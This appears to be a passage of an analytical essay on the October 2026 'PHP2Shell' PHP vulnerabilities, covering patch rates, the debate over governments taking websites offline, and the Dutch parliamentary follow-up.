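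CISA added Fragnesia to its KEV catalogue on 28 October and gave federal agencies until 31 October to fix it. It noted that attackers could combine the flaw with the two PHP vulnerabilities. CISA evidently took this method seriously, whether or not it believed Dream's account of the victim.

### How many servers had the patch

On 22 October, Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services running affected versions and about 1 million running a fixed version. By 27 October, its tracker showed more than 10 million of 42 million patched, according to Greig. The patched share rose from about 2 per cent to about 24 per cent in five days.

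These are services, and one host can run many, which may be why the total is so much larger than Censys' earlier figure of 2.6 million hosts. The scan could miss repairs that a Linux distributor had made to old versions, so the true share of repaired services was probably somewhat higher.

After six days three-quarters of the services were still unpatched, but many of their owners had no official patch to install. About 58 per cent of the hosts in the earlier figure ran end-of-life versions. If the same share held for services, which is far from certain, only about 18 million of the 42 million could have taken the official patch without first moving to a newer branch. The 10 million patched would then be more than half of those. Owners with a supported version may have responded fairly quickly, while few owners of old sites did anything.

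Hartholt reported on 23 October that the Dutch business radio station BNR had checked more than 900 municipal websites and found more than 50 that were possibly still vulnerable because of outdated PHP. BNR also found ministry and provincial websites that might be at risk.

The Dutch municipalities look much better patched than the internet as a whole, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Censys counted services that had the fix and BNR counted sites that seemed to lack it. If BNR also relied on visible version numbers, its count could be too high or too low.

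BNR's result also points to another weakness in the Dutch response, which left the decision to each owner. This worked least well for owners who had not noticed that they had a decision to make. Hundreds of public bodies had lost a website or a supplier's system on Wednesday, many of them with current software that took an evening to patch. Two days later, some of the sites with the oldest software may have been online and unrepaired.

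It is unclear how far the patched share rose in November. Servers that Censys counted as patched in October needed the project's further security releases of 19 November, so the October figures also went out of date. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that could let attackers run code in a similar way.

### The argument over the takedowns

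Most of the public argument was about the alarm in general. Luitjes, the bluntest critic, was annoyed with AI security vendors who had told people to patch within 15 minutes, but he agreed that the flaws were critical and that owners should patch as soon as possible. On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted to PHP2Shell and the other flaws that AI had uncovered in what some called "Black October".

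Neither argued that governments should have kept their websites up, so that case has to be put together from the critics' comments on the attacks and from what the public lost.

On the other side, Vimal Kumar of the University of Waikato had told owners to take their sites down, if they could, until they had patched. CISA gave similar advice for systems that owners could not update immediately, and kept it in the alert after early fears of a mass attack had faded. Calderone accepted that there had been no internet-wide disaster, but still agreed with the official advice to patch at once.

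The simplest argument for the takedowns is that there was no patch, which was true when Dutch and Finnish officials acted on the morning of 21 October. They could have put their sites behind a filter such as Cloudflare's, but a government can't move hundreds of websites in one morning. The argument no longer applied to sites running a supported version once the patch was released at 13:30 UTC. The Canadian shutdown, and the British services still down on Thursday, need a different justification, such as time to test the update or software too old to run it.

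Officials also did not know what attackers knew. Copies of Calif's video were circulating, and Chainguard had published the fix early. Luitjes would reply that attacking a prepared test server is very different from attacking a real website. He was right about the public exploits, but he was writing on 23 October, when he could examine the code.

*How likely is successful mass exploitation of PHP2SHELL?* (2026), a blog post published on 21 October by the security consultancy PwnDefend, took a calmer view. It rated the situation as high alert but not active exploitation, and cautioned that nobody should be too sure of a prediction in such circumstances. An official could have accepted this assessment and still shut down a site full of personal data.

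The argument from AI has proved only partly right. On 21 October, Greig wrote that most attackers could use AI to produce a working exploit in under an hour. The first well-evidenced successful attacks came on 23 and 24 October, two to three days after the patch. AI did help the attackers, since Dream found AI tools among their files, but an hour was far too short an estimate for real servers.

Two or three days is still much less time than a department needs to replace a site built on PHP 7.4. Andrew Obadiaru, the security chief at Cobalt, called the quiet after the patch "borrowed time" and expected defenders to have days, not weeks, once botnets had a working technique. Hutchins added that someone had built a scanner to find vulnerable servers, so attackers probably had lists of targets ready. The AI argument is therefore a stronger reason for a long shutdown of old sites than for the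 one-night shutdowns of current sites that governments mostly carried out.

### Services, advice and the missing attacks

The most obvious argument against the takedowns is the loss of services. For part of a working day or longer, people could not check MijnOverheid, see Rijkswaterstaat's full traffic overview or read the papers for a council meeting. Defenders of the takedowns usually reply that most of the well-known sites came back within about a day and that no serious harm is known to have resulted. But official counts would not include someone who failed to submit a form on Wednesday and gave up.

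Another reply concerns the risk to visitors. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes* that researchers had warned a compromised site could put its visitors at risk. A fake login page at a real government address would fool nearly everyone, and people could protect themselves only by staying away.

Some agencies took down the sites where they published advice. NCSC-NL had a separate site for its advisories, but administrators in Australia may have found only a post on X. This is a good reason to host emergency advice elsewhere, but it does little to justify leaving a vulnerable server online.

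The lack of successful attacks in the first hours is a stronger objection. Dutch, German and Japanese officials still knew of none a day after the patch. Taking sites offline can't explain much of this, though supporters of the takedowns might argue that it does. More than 41 million affected PHP services were still reachable on 22 October, and if anyone had had a reliable mass attack, it would have hit them.

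A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. GreyNoise's six successes and Dream's 24 firewalls make 30. Even if the real number were a thousand times as high, it would be less than 0.1 per cent of the 42 million services. In the earlier illustration, where a break-in was 200 times as bad as a day offline, a shutdown was worthwhile only if it had more than a 0.5 per cent chance of preventing a break-in.

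The risk behind this average was very uneven, though. Dream's attackers broke into 24 of the 240 firewalls on their final list, or one in ten, and then concentrated on the two that looked like government property. A government website with valuable data behind it was more likely than a bakery's to be on an attacker's list. Closing public websites would not have stopped those attackers, because they came in through firewalls. An organisation with an open firewall settings page would have done better to close that on 21 October than to spend the day switching off its home page.

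### What officials could have known on 21 October

The assessment of the takedowns depends on whether it is based on what officials could have known before the patch or on what came out in the following weeks.

| Question | Before the patch on 21 October | Learned later |
|---|---|---|
| Did a working attack exist? | Yes, among the researchers who found the flaws | Other people had working code by 24 October |
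| Were attackers trying to use the flaws? | Cloudflare had reported early attempts | Somebody had tried on 17 October, on Amazon's decoy |
| How hard were real servers to attack? | Unclear to almost everyone | Hard, largely because of ASLR, though not impossible |
| What was most at risk? | Potentially anything running PHP | Quiet sites with standard set-ups, and exposed firewalls |

Better information might not have made officials calmer. The people who had found the flaws understood them best that morning, and their attacks had worked in tests, so a fully briefed minister would have had more reason to worry than one who had only read the rumours.

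It was therefore reasonable to take sites holding personal data offline for the hours until the patch, even though doing so probably prevented very little. Shutting down a site that only published information is harder to defend, unless it shared a server with something more important. In hindsight, officials were also justified in keeping a few old sites offline for much longer, because working attacks were spreading by the time the well-known sites had returned.

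Turning the decision into a standing rule would be a mistake. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported on 26 October that researchers had disclosed another PHP flaw that could lead to remote code execution, and that it would not get an emergency patch. A government that always went offline when a serious flaw became public without a fix would have had to do so again within a week, and there is no sign that any did.

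### Questions in the Dutch parliament

The clearest official follow-up was in the Netherlands. In the questions of 22 October, Kathmann had also asked what the government would do about problems caused by the shutdowns. Van Weel's answer reached parliament on 2 December, 41 days later, although the normal limit is three weeks. He opened with NCSC-NL's advice to weigh the risks, which put responsibility for each shutdown on the site's owner.

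Another member of parliament, El Boujdaini of the D66 party, asked on 29 October about outdated software in government. That may be the more useful subject, because old PHP versions turned minutes of patching into weeks of work. On 20 November the government replied that it needed more time, according to 1848.nl's *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van het lid El Boujdaini over verouderde software* (2026). It promised to answer as soon as possible but gave no date.

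It is unclear whether Finland, France, Britain, Canada or Australia has reviewed its shutdowns, or how much the shutdowns cost. Even a rough estimate would have to include overtime for IT staff, payments to contractors and the cost of handling calls that people made because a website was down. Much of this spending would be spread across the budgets of hundreds of bodies, few of which had a reason to add it up.
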